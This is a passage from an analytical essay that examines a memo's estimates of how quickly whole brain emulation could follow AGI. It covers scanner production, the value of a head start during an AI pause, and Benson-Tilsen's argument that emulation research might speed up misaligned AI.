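Scanning a human brain in three months would take 64,000 of the memo's hypothetical expansion microscopes. With parts bought in bulk at $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope, they would cost $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion, which fits the budget. But the world makes only a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind a year. Suppliers of cameras, lasers and precision stages would have to expand more than a hundredfold while the biologists were still working on neurons and mice.

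Laboratory space is a smaller problem than the memo suggests. A cubic millimetre of tissue that swells sixteenfold in every direction becomes a block 16 millimetres wide, with a volume of about 4 millilitres. The memo gives a width of 16 centimetres and a volume of about 4 litres. In a one-year scan, the gel in preparation at any moment would fill about 27 litres, not 27 cubic metres.

#### Reasons it could be quicker

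A team in a hurry could overlap the steps, for example by scanning a human brain before finishing the mouse tests. If the scan recorded more molecules than anyone expected to need, it might still be useful after later discoveries about neurons. Scanning early would be reckless if the brain belonged to a dying person hoping to survive, but less so if the donor had already died and the aim was to emulate a generic brain.

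AI might also invent a better scanner. The memo's author doubts this, partly because the scanner would have to extract petabytes of information from a living brain without harming it. That argument is weaker than it sounds. At 100 bits per synapse, the wiring of a human brain comes to about 1.7 × 10^16 bits, which could be sent out over a year at about 540 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a good home internet connection. The harder problem is getting a sensor close enough to each of 170 trillion synapses without damaging the tissue. In 2013, Eth and colleagues were counting on probes that could do this, but nobody has made them.

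Work done before AGI could shorten the delay too. The memo estimates that all of it would save only half a month if AGI is three years away, and three months if it is twenty years away. The second figure seems much too low. On Schons's schedule, researchers would have emulated a mouse by 2046. If they had also learned the rules of plasticity, little would remain except the human scan, which takes 2 to 4 of the original 7 to 20 months.

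#### Reasons it could be slower

AGI and superintelligence may not arrive together. A program that can do an ordinary scientist's job would help with emulation, but it wouldn't make analysis and planning free, which is what the memo assumes. Human-level AI would also have many uses more profitable than emulation. The same laboratories, robots and money could go into curing diseases, which would help far more people sooner and reduce the number who want to be uploaded.

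Testing on monkeys, or testing an emulation's long-term behaviour, would add to the total. Governments would have to allow a procedure that kills the patient and decide what to do with an emulation that worked badly, and better microscopes would not speed up either decision.

Forecasters seem to find these reasons persuasive. By December 2024, 49 people had answered the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* Their combined forecast was 1.5%, though forecasts ranged up to 30%. Five years is three times the memo's longest estimate for the technical steps, so the 1.5% implies that AGI will be much less capable than the memo assumes, or that nobody will pay for the project promptly. Either is plausible, but 1.5% looks too low for something a single determined government or billionaire might bring about.

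#### If governments pause other AI

An earlier emulation would matter most during a pause in AI development, if supporters hoped to use emulated researchers before the pause ended. The memo estimates how much a head start would help by assuming that the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and that emulation takes T months. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the pause would have collapsed in the last Δ of those T months. For a small Δ, the chance of that is about hΔe^(−hT), which peaks at Δ/(eT) when h = 1/T.

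The memo's author estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would bring emulation forward by 0.3 months. If emulation takes 12 months, the chance that this makes the difference is at most 0.9%, and the author considers 0.3% more realistic. The result depends heavily on the 0.3 months. If the whole field's earlier work saved six months instead, the exact version of the formula gives a chance of about 24% at the same rate of collapse. Saving six months would take far more than $100 million, but supporters who expect a long wait for AGI might still want to start now because of that higher chance.

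### Could emulation research bring AGI closer?

Emulation research might also influence the development of other AI. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes three routes to human-level AI: building it from the ground up, basing it loosely on the brain, and emulating a brain. Research on emulation could help someone build a brain-inspired AI. Foresight Institute's account of its 2023 workshop mentions this as a long-standing worry on which people had reached no consensus.

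In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that researchers will have many partial emulations before they have a whole one, because they will learn to model different parts and processes of the brain at different times. If those partial models aren't powerful, a complete emulation is still far away. If they are powerful, AI companies will take the useful pieces and build something that thinks well without sharing human values. Benson-Tilsen would welcome a faithful emulation, because he thinks an emulated person might be able to protect humanity from dangerous AI. But he thinks the research does harm until it succeeds completely, and that it is much more likely to stall partway.

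He considers several ways around the problem. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but he doubts that anyone could do so over the many years it would take. It could copy brains without understanding them, but the tools for copying a whole brain would also copy a useful piece of cortex. It could leave out learning, which is where he thinks the dangerous knowledge lies, but the emulated person would then function for only about a minute. He expects that to be no more useful than a language model. Researchers might also train a network to fill the gaps in their data. He objects that it is easier to train a program to be capable than to be human, so each gap filled this way weakens the reason for preferring an emulation to other AI.

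The memo uses the historical record and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In its list of 20 major innovations in deep learning, neuroscience directly inspired only two, the original idea of neural networks and the convolutional networks used for images. The author guesses that neuroscience now contributes about 3% of AI progress. The kinds of neuroscience that matter for AI receive $1 billion to $2 billion a year, so $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending. Multiplying 3% by 7% gives 0.21% of a year, or 0.8 days, within the memo's range of 0.2 to 4 days. The result doesn't depend on how far away AGI is, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but also makes $100 million a smaller share of total spending.

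This estimate treats an emulation project like average neuroscience research, an assumption Benson-Tilsen rejects. He accepts that AI has borrowed little from the brain so far, but he thinks this is because neuroscientists have understood so little of it. A successful emulation project would have to discover how neurons learn, which is what AI developers would most like to copy. If a $100 million project had a 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by five years, it would bring AGI forward by 18 days on average, more than twenty times the memo's central figure. Nobody has good evidence for or against a chance that small.

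Scanning may be less risky than other emulation research. Someone who appears to be Steven Byrnes replied to the post, agreeing that an unspecified emulation project would probably do harm but making an exception for mapping whole brains. Benson-Tilsen has some sympathy for this view. A wiring diagram doesn't contain the brain's learning rules, so it gives AI developers less to borrow, but emulation researchers would still lack those rules, which are the hardest part of their work.

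The danger also shrinks as AGI gets closer. If AGI is due in 2028, no laboratory that opens now can bring it forward by five years, and AI companies have little reason to wait for neuroscience while their own methods are improving quickly. Benson-Tilsen's argument is strongest if AI progress stalls or governments pause it. Brain research might then offer AI developers a new way forward, just when supporters of emulation would be asking for the most money.
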